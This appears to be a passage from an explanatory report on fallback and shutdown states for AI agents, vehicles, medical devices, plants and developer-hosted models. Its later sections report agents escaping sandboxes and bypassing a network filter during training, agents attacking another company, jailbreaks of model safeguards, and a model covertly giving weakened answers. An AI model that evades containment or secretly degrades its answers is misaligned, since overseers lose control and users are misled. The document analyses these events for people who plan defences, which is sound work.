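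On Amazon's cloud, for example, the credentials that software receives when it takes on a role last one hour by default, and an administrator can allow up to 12 hours. An agent that obtained one-hour credentials at 14:05 can use them until 15:05, even if staff cut off the supply at 14:10. If an agent renews its credentials only when they run out, a revocation at a random moment leaves it with half their lifetime on average and the full lifetime at worst:

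| Lifetime of a credential | Average time left | Longest time left | Bad records at worst, at 1.2 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 18 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 72 |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 864 |

(The error rate is the invented one from the earlier database example.)

Shorter credential lifetimes reduce the problem but don't remove it, and they make the agent more dependent on the service that issues the credentials. Changing what the existing credentials allow is better. Amazon's cloud checks the role's permissions at each request, so an administrator can add a rule that denies any request made with credentials issued before a certain time. The rule may take a short time to take effect everywhere, which is another reason to finish with a test write. The test should use credentials issued before the revocation, because new ones might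 fail while the old ones still work.

Long-lived tokens, such as the PocketOS token, keep working until somebody cancels them. An operator can cancel one quickly, but only if the token is listed in the operator's inventory.

### Work that stops halfway

Revoking an agent's write access can leave tasks half done. The operator can then finish, abort or compensate for each one. Finishing makes sense if the fault didn't affect the task. Aborting is possible if the task has had no lasting effects. If it has had some and the operator doesn't want to finish it, the operator needs to take a compensating action to offset those effects.

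In a hypothetical shop, an agent processes each order by reserving the stock, charging the customer's card and then booking the delivery. If the operator withdraws the agent's write access just after it charges a card $120, the customer will have paid for an order that has no delivery booked.

Ending the agent's database session doesn't solve this. The database can undo its own incomplete changes, but it can't undo the charge, which a payment company processed outside the shop's transaction. If the database also undoes the stock reservation, the shop may sell the same item to somebody else.

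What staff should do depends on how far the order got and on whether they trust it:

| Last thing the agent did | If the order is sound | If the order is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved the stock | Charge the card and book the delivery | Release the stock |
| Sent the charge but received no reply | Find out whether the charge went through, then continue | Find out whether the charge went through, refund it if so, then release the stock |
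| Charged the card | Book the delivery | Refund the card, then release the stock |
| Booked the delivery | Nothing | Cancel the delivery, refund the card, then release the stock |

Staff need to know what went wrong before they choose a column. If the agent has been booking deliveries to the wrong addresses, the $120 charge is probably correct, and staff can book the delivery by hand. If it has been charging the wrong prices, the $120 may be wrong, and completing the order would let that charge stand. When the cause is still unknown, staff can keep the stock reserved and tell the customer about the delay, which leaves both options open for a few hours.

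Compensating actions usually undo the original steps in reverse order. Here the shop refunds the customer before releasing the stock, because either step might fail. If the refund succeeds and the release fails, the shop has an item it can't sell for a while. If the shop releases the stock first and the refund then fails, the customer has lost $120 and may have lost the item too.

The second row is the most awkward case. The agent sent the charge, but its connection ended before the payment company replied, so the shop doesn't know whether the customer has paid. Sending the charge again could charge the customer twice, taking $240, but the shop could end up giving the goods away if the agent doesn't resend it.

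An idempotency key solves this problem. It is a unique label that the shop attaches to a request, such as "order 4817, charge". If the payment company receives a second request with the same key, it returns the result of the first one and doesn't charge the card again. Staff can therefore safely repeat the request with the same key if they still want the charge to go through. If they don't, they should look up the payment first, because repeating the request would charge the card if the original never arrived.

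A shop has to save each payment's idempotency key before it sends the request, and every retry has to use the same key. If the agent creates a new key for each retry, the payment company treats it as a new purchase, so ordinary software outside the agent should create the keys. Payment companies may keep keys for only a limited time, so a shop that resumes its queue after a three-day outage should check old charges individually. Refunds need their own keys, since a repeated refund costs the shop money.

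Compensation also depends on permissions. Once the operator withdraws the agent's payment rights, the agent can't issue refunds, so staff need a separate account that can, along with a record of what to reverse. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical changes to a fixed script, which can save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact steps to restore it. This design is sensible for database records, but for a card payment the undo file can at most describe the refund.

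### Read-only, drafts, a sandbox or a full stop

Read-only mode suits a database agent because people can still use what it finds. It is less useful for an agent whose job is only to make changes. Two other partial states are draft-for-approval mode, in which the agent prepares each change and a person carries it out, and sandbox-only mode, in which the agent works on an isolated copy and nothing it does reaches the live system.

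The table shows what remains available to four kinds of agent in each fallback state. The entries are judgements, and the cost comparison described earlier can help in choosing between the states.

| | Read-only | Draft for approval | Sandbox only | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent | Lookups continue | Staff check and enter corrections | The agent tests corrections on a copy | Staff do lookups and corrections |
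| Coding agent | It can explain code and look for faults | Developers review and merge its changes | It can write and test code, but nobody releases it | Developers work alone |
| Payment agent | It can report the status of payments | Staff release each payment | Useful for finding the fault, but nobody gets paid | Staff handle all payments |
| Email agent | It can sort and summarise mail | Staff read and send each message | Useful for finding the fault, but nobody gets a reply | Staff read and answer all mail |

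None of the partial states stops a leak by itself. For example, a read-only email agent may still show one employee's mail to another in its summaries.

Restricting an agent to drafting changes limits it only if it lacks permission to carry them out. Railway's staged changes are one example of this mode. According to Abdelwahab, they collect proposed changes to a project so that the user can compare them with the current state and discard individual ones before any take effect. They didn't protect PocketOS because the agent's token gave it access to a route that bypassed them.

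The person who approves a draft also has to understand it. When a user publishes an app on Replit after renaming a table or column, Replit asks the user to confirm the rename, and without that confirmation the data is lost. A reviewer who sees only a new column name could easily miss this risk. The approved version should be the one that takes effect. If staff approve an $80 refund and the agent then writes a new payment request, the amount may have changed, so the payment software should execute the stored draft.

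Approval can also come after the agent finishes its work. IT Brew describes a cleaning company where an agent decides whether a form should update an old record or create a new one. A second agent collects the new records in a temporary area, and an employee can undo a mistaken overwrite. This takes less of the employee's time than approving every record, but it depends on the second agent detecting the mistake.

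Sandbox-only mode fits coding agents best, because they can do much of their work on a copy. The sandbox must contain no credentials for the live system. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, which resembled sandbox-only mode, when it deleted the live data. A sandbox filled with real customer records can also leak them, so invented records are safer.

### What nobody can undo

Operators cannot undo everything an agent does. Rubrik, which sells a tool for reversing agents' changes, stores snapshots of the systems it monitors and can restore files, databases and code from them. Its general manager for AI, Devvret Rishi, warned in IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

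After an agent sends an email, the company can send a correction, but the recipient still has the original and may already have acted on it. After a bank transfer is complete, the sender's bank can ask for the money back, but may not get it if the recipient has spent it or refuses to return it. If an agent discloses a password, staff can limit the harm by changing it, which they can't do with a medical diagnosis.

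For such actions, a hold before the final step is more useful than a plan to reverse it. The "undo send" button in some email programs works this way, since the program simply waits a few seconds before sending. With *r* as the number of harmful actions an hour, *T* as the time to safe state and *h* as the length of the hold, both in hours, the number that escape is:

*escaped actions = r × (T − h), or zero if h is longer than T*

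Suppose a faulty email agent writes 200 harmful messages an hour, and staff need 13 minutes to notice the fault and freeze the outbox. If messages are sent immediately, about 43 go out before the freeze. Holding each message in the outbox for five minutes reduces this to about 27, and holding it for 15 minutes stops all of them. The freeze has to cover messages already in the outbox, because revoking the agent's write access would only stop new ones.

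The hold also delays harmless messages. A fifteen-minute delay is barely noticeable for a monthly newsletter, but a login code that arrives that late is unusable. The operator can exempt login codes if ordinary software sends them from a fixed template, and hold only the messages that the agent composes.

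## Systems that cannot simply stop: vehicles, clinics and plants

When staff withdraw a database agent's write access, the records stay as they are, but stopping a physical system can cause harm. A two-legged robot that loses power while carrying a crate falls over, and a person with type 1 diabetes whose insulin pump stops can become dangerously ill within hours. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no single response is always safe, because an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with something. The robot carrying the crate should probably put it down before shutting off.

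An operator can still prepare the target states before launch. But a person or program then has to choose the right one during the fault, and can choose wrongly even if every state is well designed.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition. When a trip can't or shouldn't continue, the driver or the automated system brings the vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash. The definition doesn't specify where the vehicle must stop, so a parking bay and the middle lane of a motorway can both qualify.

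Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name "minimal risk condition" is misleading, because the risk need not be the lowest available. When NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated robotaxis that had come to a standstill, it noted that immobilised vehicles can increase the risk of a crash.

Under UN Regulation 157, an automated lane-keeping system first prompts the driver to take over. If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A severe fault can start the manoeuvre sooner.

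At that deceleration, a car needs *v*²/2*a* = 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h, the regulation's original speed limit, and 163 metres from 130 km/h, the limit after a later amendment. The original regulation had the car stop in its own lane. Stopping there is reasonable in a traffic jam, where everyone is moving slowly, but much more dangerous on an open motorway at night.

### Cruise, October 2023: the wrong state for the situation

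On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated the robotaxi. Koopman reconstructed what followed from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The robotaxi hits the woman at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly classifies the collision as a side impact |
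| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving |
| 5.8 seconds | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow down |
| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

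The Cruise robotaxi pulled over, which was its planned fallback for a minor side impact. Clearing the lane makes sense in that case, but according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent found that the car had misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checks for broken components would not have detected a fault.

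The degraded mode that cut the manoeuvre short relied on a much cruder signal. The software detected that a wheel was spinning abnormally, although it hadn't recognised that a person was trapped. Without that signal, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Suppose, using invented figures, that staying in the lane after a crash does 1 unit of harm, through blocked traffic and the chance of a second collision, and that driving off with somebody underneath does 10,000. Pulling over then does less expected harm only if the probability that somebody is there is below 1 in 10,000. Cruise's car had braked because its software presumed that the unidentified object ahead might be a vulnerable road user, and two seconds later the software had no grounds for being that confident that nobody was underneath.

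Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote staff, and that it not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be under the car. He suspects that Cruise's designers were responding to public anger about earlier robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic. His reconstruction is limited because the Exponent report is heavily redacted and he advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

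Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) quotes the company's statement that an updated car would have remained stationary in the October crash. Cruise had stopped operating by the time the regulator closed its investigation in January 2025.

### Waymo, December 2025: one fallback for a whole fleet

Waiting for remote staff works only if somebody is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

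Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. Waymo says the outage produced so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. The company eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

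Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they had worked in smaller outages. It doesn't give the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of cars that got stuck. Invented figures can show how such a system fails:

- A fleet has 500 cars. On a normal day each car needs a check once every five hours, so about 1.7 requests arrive each minute.
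- Twenty remote staff take 30 seconds per check, so they can answer 40 requests a minute, about 24 times the normal demand.
- In a power cut, each car needs a check after every ten minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, 50 requests would arrive each minute.

Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue settles at a fixed length. Staff answer 40 requests a minute, and each answer lets a car drive for ten minutes, so 400 cars are moving at any time. The other 100 wait at junctions for 2.5 minutes each. Real traffic would make this worse, because a waiting car blocks the vehicles behind it. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted in a commentary that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then need to free cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car as a separate case.

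Staffing that looks ample for individual faults can therefore be inadequate when one cause affects many cars. The fleet needs its own target state and trigger. In the example, withdrawing 100 cars early would reduce demand to the 40 requests that staff can answer, and a prudent operator would withdraw more to leave a margin. Parking the whole fleet at once creates another bottleneck in parking space.

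Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This deals with the backlog, but people will check fewer crossings on the days when the streets are most chaotic. Waymo published no figures on how often the checks had prevented a mistake, so outsiders can't judge what is lost by making fewer of them.

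### Traffic signals: an average can hide the loss

*SIGMA*, the simulated traffic controller described earlier, provides a rare measurement of what a system loses in its fallback state. When its language model fails, the controller loses the priorities it takes from instructions such as "ambulance approaching from the north".

| Share of episodes in which the language model fails | Average wait, emergency vehicles | Average wait, all vehicles | Vehicles through the junction per interval |
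|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 seconds | 77.5 seconds | 9.26 |
| 10% | 28.4 seconds | 76.8 seconds | 9.98 |
| 50% | 47.9 seconds | 76.2 seconds | 10.15 |
| 100% | 72.4 seconds | 74.9 seconds | 10.31 |

When the language model is always down, emergency vehicles wait three times as long, while traffic as a whole moves slightly better because nobody has to make way for them. A city that monitored only average waiting time would conclude that the failure had improved the service. Operators therefore have to measure how a degraded mode affects the people who depended on the missing function.

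Even in the fallback, emergency vehicles waited less on average (72.4 seconds) than under conventional fixed-time signals (91 seconds). But the average can mislead, because *SIGMA* also reports that 84.7% got through within 60 seconds, which means the slowest 15.3% must have waited at least 141 seconds on average. The 84.7% figure may be unreliable, though, because the study attributes it to 50 observations, which could only produce multiples of 2%.

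The experiment covers only one simulated junction. It doesn't test what happens if the language model sends the ambulance's green light to the wrong road, an error that would not trigger the fallback. The model is easy to replace, though, because the design works with any source of valid priorities. For example, a city could give dispatchers a panel with one button for each approach road.

### Insulin pumps: a lower mode with a long record

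An automated insulin system consists of a glucose sensor, a pump, and software that adjusts the dose every few minutes. If the sensor readings stop, the software can't calculate the right dose. Stopping the pump would be dangerous because it supplies only short-acting insulin and the patient has no other source.

Insulin pump manufacturers have settled on a fallback between stopping insulin and continuing to adjust it automatically. Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ software returns the pump to the patient's preset hourly rates after about 20 minutes without glucose readings, and resumes automation when the readings return. Patients used preset rates for decades before Control-IQ, so doctors know how well they work.

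Trial data give a rough idea of how often patients are in this mode. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 112 people assigned to a Control-IQ system had it in automated mode for a median of 90% of the time. The other 10%, or 2.4 hours a day, covers time out of automated mode for any reason, including sensor changes and switching the automation off, so lost readings account for only part of it.

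The same trial suggests how much glucose control worsens in the lower mode. Glucose was in the target range 71% of the time in the automated group and 59% in a comparison group of 56 people without the automation. The comparison group could still see their sensor readings, so patients who have lost theirs would probably do somewhat worse.

Unlike Cruise's software, the pump doesn't have to interpret a complicated scene, because missing readings are easy to detect and the response is the same whatever caused them. False readings are harder to handle. If the sensor reports a plausible glucose level that is higher than the true one, the software may deliver too much insulin, and nothing triggers a switch out of automated mode. The preset rates can also go out of date. Someone who has relied on the automation for two years and lost a lot of weight may have rates that are now too high, so the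 patient and doctor need to review them regularly.

### Plants: a safety system that ignores the optimiser

Chemical plants have long kept the job of running efficiently separate from the job of staying safe. Control software adjusts temperatures, flows and pressures, and some plants now let AI choose the settings. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR announced that an AI had controlled a distillation unit at a JSR plant for 35 days.

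A safety instrumented system, separate from the plant's optimising software, has its own sensors, logic and valves. When a measurement passes a fixed limit, it takes the equipment to a predefined state within seconds, whatever the software has commanded. Engineers choose each valve's safe position individually. If a valve's power or air supply fails, a spring typically closes it if it carries fuel and usually opens it if it carries cooling water.

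Such a system also depends on correct measurements, which engineers can make more reliable by adding sensors. One common design uses three pressure sensors and shuts the unit down when at least two read above the limit. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of showing a false high reading at a given moment. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two do so is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The same calculation applies to sensors that miss a real rise in pressure. The errors are not independent if all three sensors connect to the vessel through one pipe, because a blockage would affect them all.

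The separation also has to withstand attackers. In 2017 intruders installed malicious code on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down when the controllers detected a fault, but the incident showed that an attacker can target the last line of defence directly. An AI agent that can change the safety system's limits would undermine the separation in the same way, so an operator should not give it any credentials for that system.

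A safety system can stop a plant but can't run it. Restarting is expensive, and start-ups and shutdowns are riskier than steady operation. If the AI layer fails, the operator would therefore like to keep the plant running without it, provided the staff can choose the settings themselves.

Some people working on AI safety propose that a plant should have to show in advance that it can run for 72 hours without its AI layer, and that staff can bring each unit under stable manual control within a set time, such as 30 minutes. The plant would also record how many mistakes staff make without the AI and how many staff have practised working without it. These numbers are suggestions, and no measurements support them. Seventy-two hours is still sensible because it includes night shifts, when the most experienced engineers are at home.

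### What it costs to keep human skill current

The proposal is based on the worry that people lose skills when software does the work for them. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft mostly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

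There is some evidence of skill loss from medical AI too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the loss is real, it appeared within months among experienced doctors.

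Both studies suggest that plant staff should practise the judgements the AI normally makes, such as choosing a safe temperature or noticing that a sensor is wrong. Written instructions alone won't maintain those skills, and staff may not follow the instructions, as happened during the hospital computer downtimes described earlier.

An operator can compare the cost of practicing without the AI with the benefit, which is that crews are more likely to keep the plant running when the AI fails. In an invented example, a plant has five crews, and each works four shifts a year without the AI. Each of these shifts loses $1,000 in efficiency, or $20,000 a year in total, and instructors and a simulator bring the annual cost to $50,000. The AI layer fails once every two years on average, and a shutdown costs $400,000. If practice reduces the probability that a failure leads to a shutdown by *d*, it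 saves an average of 0.5 × *d* × $400,000 a year, so it pays for itself when *d* is more than 25 percentage points.

At a plant where a shutdown costs only $40,000, the same programme could never pay for itself, and stopping would be the better target state. Counting injuries, which the comparison leaves out, would strengthen the case for practice at a hazardous plant. But practice on live equipment carries some risk, so crews should make their first attempts on the simulator.

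## Fallbacks decided by the model's developer

A company that builds on somebody else's model can choose target states for its own workloads, but the model's developer can also restrict the model, which affects every customer at once. A hospital and a hobbyist lose the same function, although the hospital may need it far more. The developer usually can't weigh the harm to each customer because it doesn't know what most of them have built.

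### The range of options

An early list of what a developer can do when a released model proves dangerous comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It covers limits on users, on how often they can use the model, on its features and on its applications, and ends with shutdown. It doesn't include sending a single risky request to a weaker model, which OpenAI and Anthropic now both do. With that added, the main options run from narrow to wide:

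| Option | What customers notice | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Route risky requests to a weaker model | Some answers come from another model | A classifier that spots the requests, and spare capacity on the weaker model |
| Remove a tool or feature | The model can no longer browse the web, for example | A separate switch for that feature |
| Limit who has access | Some customers lose the model | A reliable way to tell customers apart |
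| Return to an earlier version | Everyone gets the older behaviour | An earlier version that is ready to run and free of the fault |
| Withdraw the model | Everyone loses it | A way to warn customers, and something they can use instead |

In one of the report's invented scenarios, people use a model to run a destabilisation campaign against a small country. The developer cuts the number of prompts each customer can send per hour, but exempts emergency services and other critical customers that it listed in advance. In another, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the developer can repair them. The developer decides against keeping the listed customers connected because the attackers could break into their accounts. Being on such a list therefore helps but doesn't guarantee access.

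Withdrawing a model becomes harder as more customers depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, before either had many products built on it. A developer whose model runs inside thousands of products has more reason to hesitate before withdrawing it, so the narrower options matter more.

The report also recommends that developers define fallbacks for their customers before an incident. Current frameworks have other aims. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs release. According to Fortune (2026), the company won't release a model it rates as "high" risk until it has safeguards in place, which may include restricting some capabilities to trusted users. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) outlines a framework for the period after release, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon,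 Microsoft, Google and others. It scores each jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily somebody can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The outline doesn't specify what those are, so customers can't tell from it which functions would keep working.

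### Routing that developers planned before launch

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as high risk for cybersecurity as a precaution. Automated monitors look for suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older, less capable model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June with a similar arrangement, in which Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable's classifiers flag. Both companies described these fallbacks in their launch documents, so they had chosen them by launch.

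| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs of suspicious cyber activity | Requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities |
| Substitute | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.8 at launch, Opus 5 for biology by August |
| What the user sees | A notice, at first only in a test version of one program | A notice in Anthropic's apps, but a refusal through the API unless the customer has turned on the fallback |
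| Share affected, according to the developer | A "very small portion" of traffic | Less than 5% of sessions |
| Route back for legitimate users | An identity check | Access programmes for selected organisations |

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that affected users could regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity, and that the company planned to judge most cases by individual request instead of by account. Under an account-level check, one misread request could move a security firm's other work to the weaker model too.

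OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two stages of monitoring. A fast classifier identifies conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model then assesses how dangerous they are. In a test of the second stage, only 37.1% of flagged prompts and 24.1% of flagged responses were actually high-risk or harmful. OpenAI built the test from borderline cases and from attacks that an earlier monitor had missed, so these figures don't describe ordinary traffic.

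A customer also can't tell from them how often a harmless request gets rerouted. Suppose 100,000 requests include 100 dangerous ones, and a monitor catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests. It then raises 999 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags are correct, yet 99% of the harmless requests go through normally. An operator needs to know the share of harmless requests that go through, and can measure it by running its own harmless requests and counting how many the substitute answers.

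The monitor also missed attacks. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours developing a single-message jailbreak, which succeeded on about 78% of forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each. Routing therefore reduces misuse but doesn't prevent it, and OpenAI also relies on suspending accounts.

### What users of Claude Fable 5 were told

Anthropic's apps tell users when Opus has answered in Fable's place. But the 319-page system card for Fable 5 described another restriction that users couldn't see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI, without notifying users or switching to another model. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours of the release, and the company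 apologised and made the restriction visible.

A hidden restriction is worse for an operator than a refusal. Software can detect a refusal and show the customer a fixed message, but it can't react to a normal-looking answer that is worse than it should be. At a rate of 0.03%, a company with typical traffic that sends a million requests a month would expect about 300 weakened answers and have no way to find them.

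Even a visible switch can be easy to miss. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch from Fable to Opus in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. People measuring Fable's abilities had to search the logs to find which answers came from Opus.

On the API, the fallback works as follows, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*:

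1. A classifier declines the request. The response carries the success code 200, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping.
2. If the customer has turned on the fallback, the API retries the request on a model that Anthropic recommends for that type of risk, or on up to three models that the customer has chosen from a permitted list. Some types have no recommended fallback, and for those the refusal stands.
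3. The response names the model that produced the answer.
4. For about an hour, later messages in the same conversation normally go straight to the fallback model.

Because of the fourth step, a single flag can affect many answers. If a classifier flags the third message in a ten-message conversation, the weaker fallback model writes eight of the ten answers. That model also has its own usage limit, and a customer who has reached the limit gets the refusal instead.

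Agents need extra care because a classifier can trigger a refusal after the model has produced part of an answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial output when this happens. If that output included a request to change a record, the customer's software shouldn't carry it out.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with cautious settings that blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. If the new classifier still catches the dangerous requests, most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. Fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average, but they might have occurred in most sessions on a medical website.

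Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for the model, which was released in September. Part of the improvement comes from a rule change, because the company now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write attacks that use them. An operator should therefore ask whether a lower false-positive figure reflects a more accurate classifier or more permissive rules.

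### Returning to an earlier version: GPT-4o, April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. The update made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

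The time to safe state was therefore about five days, including one day for the final switch, which OpenAI says it made gradually to keep the service stable. Most of the delay came from detection. The change to the instructions was a quicker partial remedy. The earlier version was available, but it isn't clear from OpenAI's account whether the company had named it as the fallback before the update.

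### Withdrawing the model: Claude Fable 5, June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

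The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days to the return. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer because Anthropic restored its own services first.

The order called for a limit on who had access, but Anthropic withdrew access entirely because it had no way to apply a narrower limit. O'Brien and colleagues had warned in 2023 that identifying users can be difficult, especially those who reach a model through another company's product. Anthropic's account doesn't mention a suspension plan made in advance. Whether one existed is unknown, but the lack of a nationality check suggests that the company hadn't prepared for an order of this kind.

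Anthropic disputes how serious the bypass was. In its own tests, older models, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in those results, and they made no difference to customers during the suspension. The automatic fallback probably didn't help customers who had turned it on either, because it activates only when a classifier declines a request. But the suspension applied only to the two new models, so a company that had tested Opus 4.8 as a complete replacement could presumably have switched to it manually.

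Anthropic had also changed the service by the time it returned on 1 July, adding a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. A customer who went back to Fable 5 without retesting it might have found that tasks that had worked on 11 June now went to Opus.

### Pausing the developer's own work

Developers also run agents themselves during training and testing, and in 2026 they paused some of that work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI paused aspects of AI development for two weeks in August after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the first time it had done so over safety. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which previously hadn't covered every training run and internal use that involved tools.

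A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running a trained model with tools) for its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes two conditions for ending the pause: the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack the system again to look for others.

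The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, and disclosed this on 23 October. The second condition proved worthwhile, because OpenAI's test agents found further weaknesses that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it had fixed these weaknesses, and that no route to the internet was trivial to exploit without its monitors noticing. Outsiders can do little to check this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found other weaknesses in a separate review and hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

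OpenAI's public statements don't show whether it had defined either pause beforehand. OpenAI announced the conditions for ending the September pause while it was under way, and the wording suggests the company decided on the wider halt only after stopping the first run. The statement about the restart mentions "internal inference", so the pause may have had little direct effect on customers.

In July 2026, OpenAI restored limited access to a model built to work on a task for long periods, and monitored its use. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It is unknown whether either company had defined its restricted state in advance.

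### What a customer can prepare

**Pinned versions.** Many developers let customers request a fixed version of a model instead of the newest one. Pinning protects a chatbot from an update like the one to GPT-4o, provided the developer keeps the old version running. But the developer can still change the safeguards around a pinned model. Anthropic changed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in July and its biology classifier in August without changing the model's name. A customer can detect such changes by sending the same 100 ordinary requests every week and recording which model answers and how many it refuses.

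**Retirement notices.** Developers eventually switch off old model versions, usually after a warning. If the warning comes 60 days ahead and the company needs 42 days to test a replacement, it has 18 days to spare. It would miss the deadline if the notice sat unread in a former employee's inbox for 20 days, so notices should go to a shared address with a named owner.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers use contracts to establish their right to restrict a model. In the same negotiation, customers can ask how much notice they will get, whom they can call, whether they still pay during a suspension, and whether the developer keeps a list of critical users. But a contract can't override a government. The order on Fable 5 took effect immediately, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI had staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's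 request.

**Identifying end users.** A developer may also restrict a customer because of what one of that customer's users did. OpenAI can temporarily revoke access to some models when suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold. Customers can label each request with an identifier for the user who made it, which lets OpenAI act against that user without restricting the application's other users.

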